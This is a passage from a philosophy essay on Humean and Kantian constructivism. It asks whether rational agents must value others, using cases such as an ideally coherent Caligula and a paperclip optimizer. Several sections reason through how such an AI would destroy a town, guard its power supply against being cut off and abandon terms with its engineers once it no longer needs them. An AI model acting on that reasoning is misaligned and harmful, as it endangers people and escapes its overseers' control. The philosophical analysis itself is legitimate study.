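Levy traces the best-known example of such an agent to Allan Gibbard's 1999 article on Korsgaard's lectures. The ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, values the suffering of others above all, and his values contain no inconsistency or factual error. He understands exactly what his victims feel, since that is what he enjoys. He has no friend he would rather spare and no wish for a good reputation. Street accepts that he has conclusive reason to torture people. His wish to hurt them is not a mistake, although he can still be wrong about other things, such as which method hurts most.

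Street calls such agents ideally coherent eccentrics, and she thinks her verdicts about them become easier to accept when we imagine them in detail. One is an anorexic who values a trim figure more than staying alive. Street suggests that we might say "Go for it" to her if long conversations had convinced us that she was fully consistent, had no false beliefs and had no deeper commitment that conflicted with her choice.

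People may resist this partly because they think of real patients, who usually have attachments and plans that starvation would destroy, so a real patient probably is mistaken by the standard of her own values, as Street's theory implies. Actual tyrants have also often wanted loyalty that their cruelty made impossible. But this explanation works less well for the ideal Caligula, because we are troubled most by what happens to his victims, and imagining his psychology more accurately doesn't make that less troubling.

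Kantians deny that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard holds that the Mafioso fails as a rational agent because he can't justify his conduct on universal principles. The same reasoning applies to Caligula. By taking his own end to be worth pursuing, he is committed to valuing the power to set ends, in his victim as well as in himself, and torture overrides that power. On this view, his values conflict whether or not he notices.

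Humeans can't answer this by stipulating that Caligula is coherent, just as stipulating a round square doesn't make one possible. But the Kantian has to identify the conflict, and her answer relies on claims 2 and 3. If those claims fail, Caligula can value his own choices without valuing his capacity for choice, and he can agree that his victims have excellent reasons to run away without taking those reasons to count for him. He could also judge, like the egomaniac in Ayars's article, that everyone should help him cause more suffering.

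Caligula therefore gives neither side an independent argument. A Kantian with a sound proof of claims 2 and 3 could dismiss the example, while someone who finds the proof unsound has no evident inconsistency to accuse him of. The example does show that Humean constructivism conflicts with most people's firm belief that he has a reason to stop.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to his pain on future Tuesdays. The case raises a similar question without involving anyone else's interests. Street defends the man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). According to Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two ways of imagining him. In one, he stops being indifferent at midnight on Monday. He then regrets the agonizing operation he arranged for Tuesday and tries to cancel it, almost as if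 a different agent had taken over his body for a day.

On the other, he remains indifferent during the pain. Street asks us to imagine fully that he would feel the pain but stay calm, like a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the heat of burning coals. Since he wouldn't suffer in the ordinary way, his choice of Tuesday begins to look reasonable.

Chappell objects that this man, whom Street calls Indy, is no longer the one Parfit described. Indy's experience of pain changes weekly, and the change happens to fall on Tuesdays. If he lost track of the days in a dungeon, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. He might therefore prefer pain that doesn't make him suffer, and the day itself might not matter to him.

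To separate the two, Chappell offers Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday from a machine that prevents him from detaching himself, perhaps by making him believe it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent to it, but Street's description no longer makes his choice look sane.

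Chappell shows that Street's redescription doesn't make true indifference to Tuesdays seem any more rational, though he doesn't show that such indifference is inconsistent. An agent can prefer agony on Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday, know exactly what both will be like, and keep the same preference all week. Street has to say that this agent has reason to choose the agony. She also can't dismiss the case as far-fetched, because she holds that a theory of value must be tested against hypothetical cases. She can reply that the agent seems irrational to us because our own values give no weight to the day of the week. That may be true, but a realist would expect the same if the day of the week really didn't matter.

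### Contingency and the comparison with love

Street accepts that if we had come into the world with radically different values, we would have had radically different reasons. Many people think this would deprive morality of its authority. Suppose Tom keeps a burdensome promise, and then learns that he would have had no reason to keep it if his genes and upbringing had given him quite different values. He may wonder whether he was ever really bound to keep it.

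Street answers by drawing a comparison with love. A woman who met her husband because she missed a train knows that she could easily have married someone else, but she still thinks she has a real reason to look after him when he is ill. She has that reason because she loves him, and learning how she came to love him need not make her love him any less. If Tom cares about keeping faith with people, he can think about his promise in the same way.

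The philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning suggests a related reply. Bratman thinks that a person's standpoint includes both judgments about what is valuable and settled policies about how much weight to give various considerations in deliberation. A pacifist, for instance, may have a policy of never counting the usefulness of violence in its favor, while accepting that reasonable people have other policies. His policy still guides his plans over many years, and he fails by his own standard when he departs from it. A commitment can therefore have authority for a person who doesn't believe that everyone else must share it.

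Both replies help Tom, who cares about promises and wants to know whether he may go on taking them seriously, but they don't help with someone who has stopped caring. When love ends, the reasons that depended on it usually end too, but most people think that a promise still binds a person who has lost all interest in keeping it. The comparison with love also fails for the people affected, because Caligula's victims have a complaint against him, while a man has no complaint against the millions of women who don't love him.

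A Humean can still call him cruel and say that anyone who values human life has reason to stop him, by force if necessary. These reasons come from other people's standpoints and don't require his agreement. But the Humean can't add that he himself has a reason to stop, because on Street's view his reasons depend on his own values, not on those of whoever is judging him. Greif concludes that Street's theory is a form of relativism about individuals. Street could accept much of that description, so long as it left room for people to be wrong about their own reasons.

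Humean constructivism may leave no room for blaming someone like Caligula. When we blame someone for a cruel act, we usually imply that he had a reason not to do it, which is why we don't blame tigers. If Caligula had no such reason, perhaps we should regard him as we regard a dangerous animal, even though he plans ahead and knows what he is doing. Humeans can point out that his victims would be no safer if his cruelty were a mistake of reason, since an agent can ignore a norm that has authority over it. That is true, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks Caligula does have a reason to stop. That person has grounds to reject Humean constructivism, provided that realists or Kantians can explain where the reason comes from.

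### Conflicting values

Caligula seems to have a reason that he shouldn't have. Levy makes the opposite complaint, that Street's view leaves some agents with too few reasons. Suppose you judge that you ought to have lunch, and the café has soup and salad. You judge that you ought to have the soup rather than the salad and, at the same time, that you ought to have the salad rather than the soup, although you know that you can't have both.

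On Street's account, open contradictions of this sort aren't genuine judgments, so neither can give you a reason. Levy stipulates that you have made no other judgment in favor of either dish. It follows that you have no reason to choose either one, although both are tasty and nourishing. Levy thinks this is clearly wrong, because you have some reason to choose each.

Street resolves other conflicts between judgments in favor of the deeper one. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her health is closely connected to nearly everything else she values, so she has conclusive reason not to eat the chili. But your judgments about soup and salad are equally shallow, so depth doesn't decide between them.

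Perhaps the reasons come from your earlier judgment that you ought to have lunch. The soup is a sufficient means to that end, though not a necessary one, because the salad would do as well. Street could add a rule that anyone who judges that she ought to pursue an end must see some reason to take any sufficient means to it. Levy replies that killing yourself is also a sufficient means of ending your hunger. The rule would give every hungry person some reason to do it, including those who sincerely and deeply judge that they have none, but Street wants such deep judgments to prevail.

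Street might make an exception for means that the agent judges she has no reason to take. Levy argues that Street would then have to allow the same exception for necessary means. Suppose a traveller judges that she must get to Rome immediately but doesn't realize that flying is the only way to do so. If she also judges that she has no reason to board a plane, the exception would remove her reason to fly, even though Street wanted to prevent ignorance from having this effect.

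The problem is real but narrower than Levy suggests. You judge that you ought to have lunch, and having the soup or the salad is a necessary means to it. Levy grants that Street can derive a reason to have one or the other. So leaving the café without eating would be a mistake, which you could avoid by picking a dish at random. But you would have no reason in favor of the soup itself. That is strange, but the example requires you to find soup tasty and not see this as any reason to eat it. Most people value pleasant food, and that gives them a reason to have each dish.

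### Agreement among human beings

Street thinks people have similar reasons because they have similar values and circumstances. In a passage that Guardo quotes, she says the similarities depend on "the existence of a shared human nature". Other Humeans have tried to say more about how much morality this common basis can support.

James Lenman starts from ordinary wants. When he wants to go for a walk and has no reason against it, such as a class to teach, he sees no need for a further fact that makes the walk worth taking. He thinks things are ultimately valuable because we desire them when we are at our best. In his moral theory, "we" refers to a community whose members want to live together on terms they can justify to one another. They work out those terms by deliberating together, so one member's desires can't settle them alone. A member who wanted to play the bass all night would have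 to propose a rule about noise that her neighbours could accept.

Julia Driver argues that contingent values need not be arbitrary. She thinks certain reasons follow from the standpoint of any social being, because of what evaluating involves for such beings. Her claim covers more than Street's examples of shared values, since it would apply to intelligent social creatures on another planet. But it doesn't extend to all rational agents, as Korsgaard's does, because a creature can be rational without being social.

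Dale Dorsey's perfectionist version of Humean constructivism relies on human nature. Roughly, the values that express an agent's nature as a human being have a special role in determining its reasons, and its individual quirks matter less. Dorsey may then be able to say that Caligula, if he is human, has reason to stop. But Caligula can ask why his human nature should count for more than the values he actually has. If human nature matters even when no one values it, Dorsey has moved closer to realism. If it matters only because of Caligula's own values, he may not have the values required.

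Each of these theories explains why people who disagree about a great deal still agree that they have reason not to kill their neighbours, but each depends on something an agent could lack. Lenman's deliberation gives reasons to those who want to live with others on acceptable terms, and a hermit who needs nothing from anyone might not want that. Street has since looked elsewhere. *Street Explains the Difference Between "Me" and "Not Me"*, in The Bates Student, reports a talk in which she drew on meditative traditions that emphasize how thin the separation is between oneself and others.

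### The optimizer as a valuer

Suppose the paperclip optimizer counts as a valuer, and the only thing it takes to be worth doing is making as many paperclips as possible. Destroying the town is necessary to its only end, so on Street's theory the optimizer has conclusive reason to destroy it. Greif's and Levy's difficulties don't arise, because they concern agents whose values or judgments conflict.

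The optimizer could still be wrong about its reasons. If its forecasts were false and sparing the town would yield more paperclips, it would have conclusive reason to spare the town, even if it never discovered the error. The townspeople might save themselves by pointing out the error. But telling the optimizer that they would die wouldn't give it a reason to spare them, unless their deaths would reduce output.

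Lenman's, Driver's and Dorsey's accounts don't change this result, because the optimizer has no wish to live with the townspeople on terms they could accept, isn't a social being in Driver's sense, and has no human nature. But its designers might have given it a second value, such as concern for human life. Whether it then had conclusive reason to spare the town would depend on how deeply it held that value, in particular whether it valued the townspeople's lives more than 100,000 paperclips. It would have this reason only because its designers happened to give it the right values, but on Street's view our own reasons are contingent in the same way, because evolution and upbringing happened to give us the values we have.

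## Other routes from rational agency to concern for others

If Korsgaard's argument fails, rational agents might still be committed to valuing other people for some other reason. Philosophers have tried to base this commitment on what an agent needs in order to act, what an ideal agent would want, the fact that agents live among other agents, and the losses that anyone who cares about anything could suffer. None of these starting points assumes that choice is the source of value, so a reader who rejects Korsgaard's premises could still accept one of them.

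### What every agent needs

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth begins with two things that he thinks an agent needs whatever it is trying to do. Freedom, as he uses the word, is control over one's own behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being covers the conditions and abilities without which one can't pursue ends successfully, such as life and health. He argues from the agent's own point of view, so we can put his argument in terms of what Ana must accept:

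1. Ana acts for ends that she regards as good, in the sense of worth pursuing.
2. She can't pursue any end without freedom and well-being.
3. So she must regard her freedom and well-being as things she must have.
4. So she must hold that other people ought at least not to take them from her, which is to claim a right to them.
5. She must claim this right simply because she is an agent with purposes.
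6. So she must grant the same right to every other agent with purposes.

The argument needs only this weaker meaning of "good". Its last step uses the criterion of relevant similarities. De Maagt accepts this criterion but points out that it extends a claim only to those who share the feature that was sufficient for it. If only people who question all their practical identities had to value their own humanity, they would have to value it only in other people who are equally reflective. Gewirth avoids this restriction because unreflective agents need freedom and well-being too.

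The step from "I need this" to "others must not take it from me" is much harder to defend. Suppose Ana and Tom are stranded in a desert with enough water for only one of them to survive. Ana needs the water, so she hides it and is prepared to fight for it. She can do this while thinking that Tom has excellent reason to take it and no reason not to. Her need explains why she will resist him, but it doesn't follow that he ought to hold back.

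Gewirth replies that if Ana denies that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone, she has to accept that they may take them. She would then be accepting that she may go without things she must have, which contradicts the third step. But "may" is ambiguous. Ana would contradict herself if she were willing to let Tom take the water, but not if she thinks only that he has no reason not to take it, since she can think that and still stop him. Bernard Williams similarly objected that an agent can oppose interference without laying down any rule about what others are permitted to do.

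A defender could say that the "ought" in the fourth step expresses only Ana's point of view. It means that, given what she needs, others ought not to interfere with it. This makes the step easier to accept, but it weakens the conclusion. Ana now has to grant that Tom, given what he needs, must say the same about her, but she doesn't have to agree with him.

De Maagt thinks that arguments like this don't need to appeal to self-interest. On his account, an agent must value what agency requires because she understands herself as an agent, not because it benefits her. This gives Ana a firmer reason to value her own freedom, since she can't set that reason aside by pointing out that her interests have changed. But the argument still has to show why her reason is also a reason for Tom.

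Like the citizenship argument, Gewirth's argument therefore has most force against agents that make claims on others. The paperclip optimizer could protect its power supply without supposing that anyone else has a reason not to cut the cable.

### From the means-end rule to categorical reasons

Street charges that the claim "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" either assumes realism or gives nobody a reason. Even without rights, the idea that every agent needs certain things might help a Kantian answer this charge. Some Kantians reply with the means-end rule, which Street herself accepts.

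Ana has a reason to pick up her bass because she wants to play well on Friday, and if she gives up the concert, she loses that reason. But some means may be necessary for pursuing any end, and staying alive is the usual example. Ana would keep her reason to stay alive if she exchanged one end for another, because she would need to be alive to pursue the new end too. She would lose it only if she had no ends. This reason is instrumental, since it depends on her having ends, but it is also categorical, since it doesn't depend on which ends she has.

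This is a good answer to Street's charge. Even if the means-end rule is a conceptual truth, it gives anyone with an end something to do, unlike "To be a parent, one must have a child." Street can't reject the rule either, because without it she couldn't explain why Joe has a reason to catch the last train. She could, however, accept categorical reasons of this sort without giving up much, because she disagrees with Kantians about whether valuing as such has moral content, and a reason to keep oneself alive has no moral content.

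Even that reason is weak. Someone who intends to kill himself has to stay alive only until he does it, and the same is true of an agent whose death would serve its ends. If the optimizer had used up all the other metal within reach, and its own casing would make 400 more paperclips, it would have reason to have its casing melted down. So every agent has a reason to stay alive for as long as its ends require, which may be a century or a few minutes.

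A Kantian can try to lengthen the list of means that every end requires. Acting on any end requires some freedom, and on the republican view, nobody is free while another person has the power to interfere with her as he pleases. Every agent might then need laws that protect her from such power. But people who live under a master's arbitrary power still cook meals, raise children and plan escapes. They lack something very important, but it isn't something that every end requires. More demanding conditions would give the list more moral content, but it is less plausible that every end requires them.

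The remaining option is to combine the argument with a separate one about other people. A reason to preserve one's own life may be trivial, since hardly anyone needs to hear it, but a reason to preserve everyone's life would be important. But Ana's reason to stay alive comes from her ends, so the same reasoning only gives Tom a reason to stay alive for the sake of his. To conclude that Ana has a reason to protect Tom's life, the Kantian again has to derive what one agent ought to do from what another needs.

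### What an ideal agent would want

Michael Smith tries to derive concern for others from the idea of an ideal agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with naturalists who identify normative facts with natural facts, such as facts about how agents would respond under idealized conditions. For Smith, an agent is something that forms beliefs about its world and acts to satisfy its desires, and an ideal agent does both supremely well. An actual agent's reasons for action depend on what its ideal counterpart would want.

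So far an ideal agent could want anything, including other people's suffering. Smith adds that an agent exists over time, and that its own desires can interfere with its thinking. For example, if Ana badly wants to believe that she is the best bass player in town, she may ignore evidence that she isn't. He argues that an ideal agent must therefore also want not to interfere with its own ability to form beliefs and satisfy its desires, and want to help make sure that it keeps this ability. He then extends both desires to other agents because, he argues, an agent is vulnerable to others much as it is vulnerable to itself at other times. If he is right, every agent has reason to help other agents and not to interfere with them.

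Michael Bukoski rejected this derivation in "A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism" (2016). Among other things, he doubts that an agent needs a desire not to interfere with itself. An agent with no tendency to deceive itself would think just as clearly without a desire to avoid self-deception, much as someone who is never tempted to drink can stay sober without resolving to.

The extension to other agents is more doubtful still. If Ana clouds her own judgment on Monday, she will be worse at carrying out her plans on Tuesday, but clouding Tom's judgment may help her plans. She sometimes depends on Tom, which gives an ideal Ana grounds for wanting him to help her, but she has grounds for wanting to help him only when doing so is a way to get his help. An agent that is supremely good at satisfying its desires will sometimes satisfy them by getting in other agents' way.

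Smith's argument has one advantage over the others, because it starts from belief, desire and persistence through time, and doesn't require an agent to reflect on its reasons or make claims on anyone. If it worked, it would cover a very wide range of agents, perhaps including the optimizer, if its forecasts and goal count as beliefs and desires.

Julia Markovits defends another version of Kantian constructivism in *Moral Reason* (2014). According to Walden, she thinks reason requires a kind of coherence stronger than logical consistency, something like what Kant called systematic unity. Suppose Cohen's Mafioso adores his children, is courteous to his neighbours and robs strangers. These attitudes don't contradict one another, but they fit together badly, and he might struggle to explain why strangers' children matter so much less than his own.

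A demand for unity could give many actual people reason to widen their concern for others. But it may not always do so, since the Mafioso could also unify his attitudes by becoming colder to his neighbours. An agent also can't fail to unify its ends unless it has several. The optimizer has only one, and it already evaluates everything else by its contribution to that end.

### Principles that others could follow

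In all of these arguments, the difficult step is from one agent to another. De Maagt distinguishes them from Kantian arguments that start from some form of interaction, such as conversation or shared action, and proceed to the conditions that make it possible. Korsgaard's argument that reasons are public is of this second kind, as is Onora O'Neill's argument.

O'Neill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, avoids both transcendental arguments and idealized pictures of rational agency. She starts from rational beings who are finite, in the sense that they are vulnerable and depend on one another. Unlike bees, whose instincts coordinate their actions in advance, these beings have to coordinate by giving one another reasons. She concludes that thinking counts as reasoning only if others could follow it. From this she infers that a plurality of agents can't coherently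 adopt principles that would destroy or undermine the agency of any of its members, which rules out principles of harming, coercing or deceiving people.

For example, suppose everyone in the town adopted the principle of lying whenever it benefited them. Nobody could rely on what anyone else said, so people could no longer plan together, and lying would soon stop being useful. This kind of test excludes some of the worst ways of treating people, though O'Neill doesn't claim that it settles every moral question.

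O'Neill's inference depends on what it means to follow a principle. This can mean understanding why someone acts on it, or acting on it oneself. The townspeople understand that the optimizer wants their land and metal. But they could not all act on a principle of demolishing whatever stands in the way of more paperclips, because some of them would be crushed. O'Neill needs the requirement that everyone could act on the principle. This requirement makes sense for anyone trying to reason with others, since there is no point in offering people a consideration they could never act on. But an agent that sends in the bulldozers without offering the townspeople any consideration isn't trying to reason with them, so this reason for the requirement doesn't apply to it.

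Human beings can seldom live like that, because they need other people for food, protection and much else, but an agent powerful enough to need nobody could. David Hume considered a similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that our humanity should lead us to treat them gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. With the optimizer, we are the weak creatures, and nothing in its description suggests that it has the humane feelings Hume relied on.

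O'Neill has some grounds for resisting this result, because she thinks people also depend on one another in their thinking. They easily rely on unsupported assumptions, and need others to criticize their reasoning. A very powerful agent might be just as prone to error, and if it killed all its critics, it would lose a way of finding its mistakes. But it could have copies of itself check each other's work, and the optimizer's forecasts are already accurate. At most, a need for criticism would give it a reason to keep some good critics alive, which wouldn't be enough reason to spare a town.

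She could also say that her requirement applies wherever several agents can affect one another, however unequal they are, which would protect the townspeople. But she argued that reasoning must be shareable because agents need to coordinate, and the optimizer has no such need. If it must still restrict itself to principles that the townspeople could act on, the reason must be something else, perhaps that they are persons whose agency matters. An argument that began from that reason would no longer derive concern for persons from the conditions of reasoning.

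Dependence can also end. A system that relies on engineers and suppliers has reason to offer them terms they can accept while it needs them. If it expects to manage without them in ten years, its current dependence gives it no reason to keep to those terms after that.

### What agents learn from their society

Walden also thinks that other people shape an agent's reasons, but he focuses on what agents absorb from their society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats agency itself as an emergent property that arises from complex interactions among agents, as some properties in biology and economics do. That may be true, but it doesn't show what an agent must care about, since someone can learn language from the people who raised him and still be hostile to them.

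In *Practical Reason Not as Such*, Walden argues that some influences on our reasoning are neither values nor features of practical reason in general. One is embodiment. For creatures like us, the problem of how to drink a cup of tea is the problem of how to bring our bodies into contact with the tea. We don't first consider teleportation and rule it out. Another is what the philosopher Sally Haslanger calls a schema, a cluster of shared concepts, beliefs and attitudes that people internalize and that guides their actions.

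Walden's main example is Igor, who lives in a society with a code of honor. When a man insults him, Igor challenges him to a duel. If reasons depend on an agent's standpoint, Igor seems to have a reason to do this. Street's means-end rule doesn't give him that reason, however, because a duel isn't strictly necessary for saving his honor. He could humiliate the man with a brilliant prank, or persuade his neighbors that honor has nothing to do with vengeance. Walden replies that these are not live options for Igor, because his upbringing limits which possibilities he takes seriously. Relative to the possibilities he does take seriously, the challenge is necessary.

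Walden compares this to Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Any set of observations is compatible with infinitely many theories, and scientists narrow them down by relying on a paradigm, a shared background that includes assumptions about which problems matter and what a solution should look like. Walden thinks an agent's background framework plays a similar role in determining its reasons.

People who grow up in a society with moral practices have this kind of framework too. They see a bicycle as someone's property and certain words as a promise. Stealing the bicycle doesn't occur to most of them, and they keep the promise unless something gets in the way. Walden concludes that if someone's framework excludes petty theft from the options she considers, she has no reason to commit it, even if she doesn't especially value other people's property rights.

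He admits that this doesn't guarantee that anyone has a reason to do what morality advises, let alone a decisive one. A strong enough desire for the bicycle can lead someone to consider theft after all, and professional burglars can train themselves out of the habits that rule it out.

A more serious problem is that people can learn bad frameworks. If Igor's schema gives him a reason to risk killing a man over an insult, the Mafioso's schema gives him reasons to carry out his code. A servant who has learned never to consider leaving a cruel master would apparently have no reason to leave. Walden, following Kurt Baier, holds that a moral order differs from mere custom because its members test it critically, so a society might eventually reform the servant's upbringing. But it seems wrong to say that he has no reason to leave until then. The view explains how people who have learned to respect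 one another can have reasons to do so without calculating anything, but not why they should have learned respect instead of servility or revenge.

It also applies only to agents that have internalized a moral schema. Nothing in the optimizer's background stops it from considering demolishing the town.

### Attachment and loss

Street has since looked for an argument that would apply to every agent. In *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016), she describes a constructivist strategy for showing that ethics is objective without relying on mysterious facts. A constructivist identifies a problem that every agent faces simply by being an agent, then shows that an ethical outlook is the best solution to it. Street thinks Korsgaard's argument follows this strategy, and she proposes a different way of carrying it out.

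The problem she has in mind is that each of us will eventually lose everyone and everything we love. She asks how anyone could live in full awareness of this without becoming anxious or depressed, and without forgetting it, denying it or going numb. People are attached to different things, so the problem differs from person to person, but she suggests that the best solution might be the same for everyone.

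Street's solution, which she calls the standpoint of pure awareness, draws partly on Buddhism. In the talk covered by The Bates Student, she introduced it with a drawing that viewers can see either as a young woman looking away or as an old woman. She suggested that we can likewise see the world with or without a sharp division between what is me and what isn't. Someone who sees it without that division identifies with a universal point of view, which, unlike their own particular point of view, is not itself vulnerable to loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as an ethics of compassion that does without the concepts of right, wrong and obligation.

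Street offers this proposal as speculative, and the step to compassion is especially uncertain. Suppose an injury ends Ana's playing for good, and she learns to see her loss without the usual division between herself and others. She might come to care about Tom's losses as much as her own. But she might also come to think that neither matters very much, since no loss can affect the point of view she now takes up. A person can treat herself and others alike by being equally indifferent to both. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, Arjuna doesn't want to fight his own relatives, and Krishna encourages him to do so partly by telling him that the true self can't be killed. However that passage is best read, it shows that people can use the idea of a self beyond loss to make killing easier to accept.

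According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such an impersonal standpoint is also in tension with the first-person perspective and may alienate an agent from her own life. A widower may not want relief from grief if he can get it only by ceasing to see his wife's death as his own loss. By his own values, this might be worse than grieving. An ideally coherent Caligula could make much the same objection. He may fear running out of victims, but he would regard an outlook that cured him of cruelty as a further loss.

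Whether an artificial system faces Street's problem depends on what counts as a loss. In a thin sense, an agent suffers a loss whenever the world falls short of what it values. The optimizer can suffer this kind of loss, because a fire could destroy its wire and reduce the number of paperclips it ever makes. But the obvious solution is to build a second warehouse. The risk of fire gives the system no reason to identify with a universal point of view, and doing so might even reduce its output.

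In a fuller sense, loss involves grief or dread, and Street's question about how to live without anxiety or depression makes sense only for beings who can have such feelings. A change of outlook could solve their problem, because they need a way to live with losses they can't prevent. A system that can't grieve or dread anything doesn't have that problem, however much it loses. So if Street means loss in the thin sense, her problem may be universal, but compassion is not generally the best solution to it. In the fuller sense, compassion is a more plausible solution, but only for agents with an emotional life something like ours.

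## Whether a non-human optimizer is the kind of agent the argument addresses

Street's remedy for loss would suit only beings with something like human feelings. Korsgaard's argument also applies to fewer agents than it may seem to, because it is meant for agents who deliberate as Ana does. Whether it applies to the paperclip optimizer at all therefore depends on Claim 1, that the system is a valuer.

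On Korsgaard's account, Ana does four things when she practises on Tuesday evening:

1. She steps back from an impulse.
2. She asks whether the impulse is a reason to act.
3. She endorses an end as good, at least in the sense of worth choosing.
4. She relies on a conception of herself.

The 1986 argument begins with an agent endorsing an end, and the argument from practical identity draws on everything in the list. Neither argument applies to a system that does none of these things.

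### A thermostat

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, treats agency as a matter of degree. The seven capacities it describes are representing the surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of options, choosing among them, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this, while a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has a little more. Chai and Railton see no good reason to deny that the vacuum cleaner is some kind of agent.

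A thermostat is much like the light switch. It has no impulse to step back from, because the temperature reading triggers its switch directly, and nobody supposes it judges warmth to be worth having. But even a system that excelled in all seven respects could do nothing on Korsgaard's list. Chai and Railton treat self-reflection and self-regulation by norms as further capacities that only more sophisticated agents have.

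### An ideal maximizer

An expected-utility maximizer gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) trace this rule to classical decision theory, which is an account of how people should choose rather than a prediction of how they will.

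Suppose the optimizer's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and it can either rebuild its factory or leave it alone. Rebuilding has a 50% chance of yielding 1,000,000 paperclips and a 50% chance of yielding 400,000, so its expected utility is 700,000. Leaving the factory alone will certainly yield 650,000, so the optimizer rebuilds.

The optimizer's choices don't show that it thinks paperclips are good. If we subtract 2,000,000 from the utility of every outcome, rebuilding the factory has an expected utility of −1,300,000 and leaving it alone has one of −1,350,000, so the optimizer still rebuilds. The numbers rank the options, but there is no point on the scale above which an outcome is worth having. Someone who found every possible outcome dreadful could make the same choices as someone who found them all delightful.

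People also rank things without endorsing the standard they use. A judge at a dog show can place a spaniel above a terrier according to the official breed standards while thinking the standards silly. She does value something, perhaps her fee or her promise to judge fairly, but we couldn't tell what from her ranking. With the optimizer, we can't tell from the definition whether it values anything at all.

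The definition is also compatible with valuing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. If Ana's preferences met those conditions, she would be a maximizer too, and she would still care about music. So neither a Kantian nor a critic can infer from the optimizer's choices whether it endorses its end.

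When the optimizer passes up 10,000 paperclips today to get 50,000 next month, it is only comparing options against a fixed goal, though this looks like resisting an impulse. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend's remark that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities, though hardly anyone has considered the possibility. An optimizer with a fixed goal doesn't update them, and it never has to consider whether a higher paperclip count is a reason to do anything.

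The optimizer probably needs a model of itself, because it has to forecast what would happen if someone cut its power. But the model need only describe it as one more machine in the factory. It would protect its own casing for the same reason it protects its wire. Ana's conception of herself as a musician is very different, because it makes some evenings seem well spent and others wasted.

### Language-model agents

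A language-model agent is harder to classify. It combines a model trained on a huge amount of text with tools for acting, such as a web browser or a payment account. In one of Chai and Railton's examples, someone asks an agent to buy her a cinema ticket, and it looks up showtimes and reviews, factors in which films she has liked before, and buys one.

Suppose an agent like this is buying wire for a paperclip factory. It starts to order from a very cheap supplier, then writes in its working notes that the price suggests the wire is stolen, that saving money wouldn't justify buying stolen goods, and that it should look elsewhere. It cancels the order. Judging by its notes, it stepped back from an inclination and asked whether it had a reason to act on it.

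The notes may not have caused the cancellation, however. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, cites research in which language models wrote plausible reasoning for conclusions that depended on how the question was framed. We could test a particular case by altering the notes and seeing whether the decision changed. If it did, we would know that the notes made a difference, but not whether the system had taken anything to be a reason. People also invent reasons after the fact, and we don't conclude that they never deliberate.

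It is more doubtful that the buyer endorses any end. According to Chai and Railton, people still set most of such agents' goals, and the agents work out only the subgoals and plans. The buyer avoids stolen wire without the factory telling it to, so it has some dispositions beyond its task, presumably from training. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, compare systems like this to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because the systems' values were imposed by others and the systems can't critically revise them. But Ana didn't choose her upbringing either, and Korsgaard requires only that she be able to question what it taught her. A language model can write out such questions, and it is hard to say what more it would have to do to count as asking them.

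For an AI, unlike for Ana, it isn't clear what the self in a conception of oneself would be. Thousands of copies of one model can run at the same time, and a copy may stop as soon as it finishes its task. If one copy writes a purchasing plan on Monday and another reads it on Tuesday, the second may follow the plan as its own earlier decision or just as another instruction. Chai and Railton think AI systems might form models of themselves, but they say that chatbots have no unified self and that what a self would be in an AI agent is still an unsolved problem. Formosa and colleagues add that a model can produce the words "I respect myself" without having any self-respect.

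### Thin and rich conceptions of agency

These cases create a dilemma for applying Korsgaard's argument to machines. The argument requires an agent who thinks her end worth choosing. If Korsgaard counts anything that selects its behavior by the expected results as an agent, the optimizer is included, but little about persons seems to follow, because such an agent need not think its end worth choosing. If she says an agent must also reflect on its impulses and endorse its ends, the requirement is met, but the optimizer may not be an agent.

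An intermediate definition of agency does not avoid the dilemma. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a May 2026 symposium at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished three levels. Minimal agents pursue goals and adapt to their surroundings. Intentional agents also have beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agents can also assess themselves and revise their beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. If forecasts are a kind of belief and a fixed goal is a kind of desire, the optimizer could be an intentional agent. But Korsgaard's argument requires a rational agent, and an intentional agent can desire paperclips and plan accordingly without ever asking whether its desire gives it a reason.

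Chai and Railton start from a thinner conception of agency. They argue that AI agents in general will need freedom, security and resources to pursue their goals, so they will have an interest in rules against coercion and deception, much as humans do. They will also want to prevent any single system from dominating the rest. This is plausible for agents of roughly equal strength, but it gives the optimizer no reason to spare a town that it can destroy with a net gain to its goals.

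The rich definition is not a problem for Kantians. Korsgaard never claimed that antelopes have moral duties, and leaving out machines that resemble antelopes in this respect does not weaken her argument. But a machine does not fall under the argument simply by becoming very good at planning, as some might have hoped.

### Samuel on the purpose of constructivism

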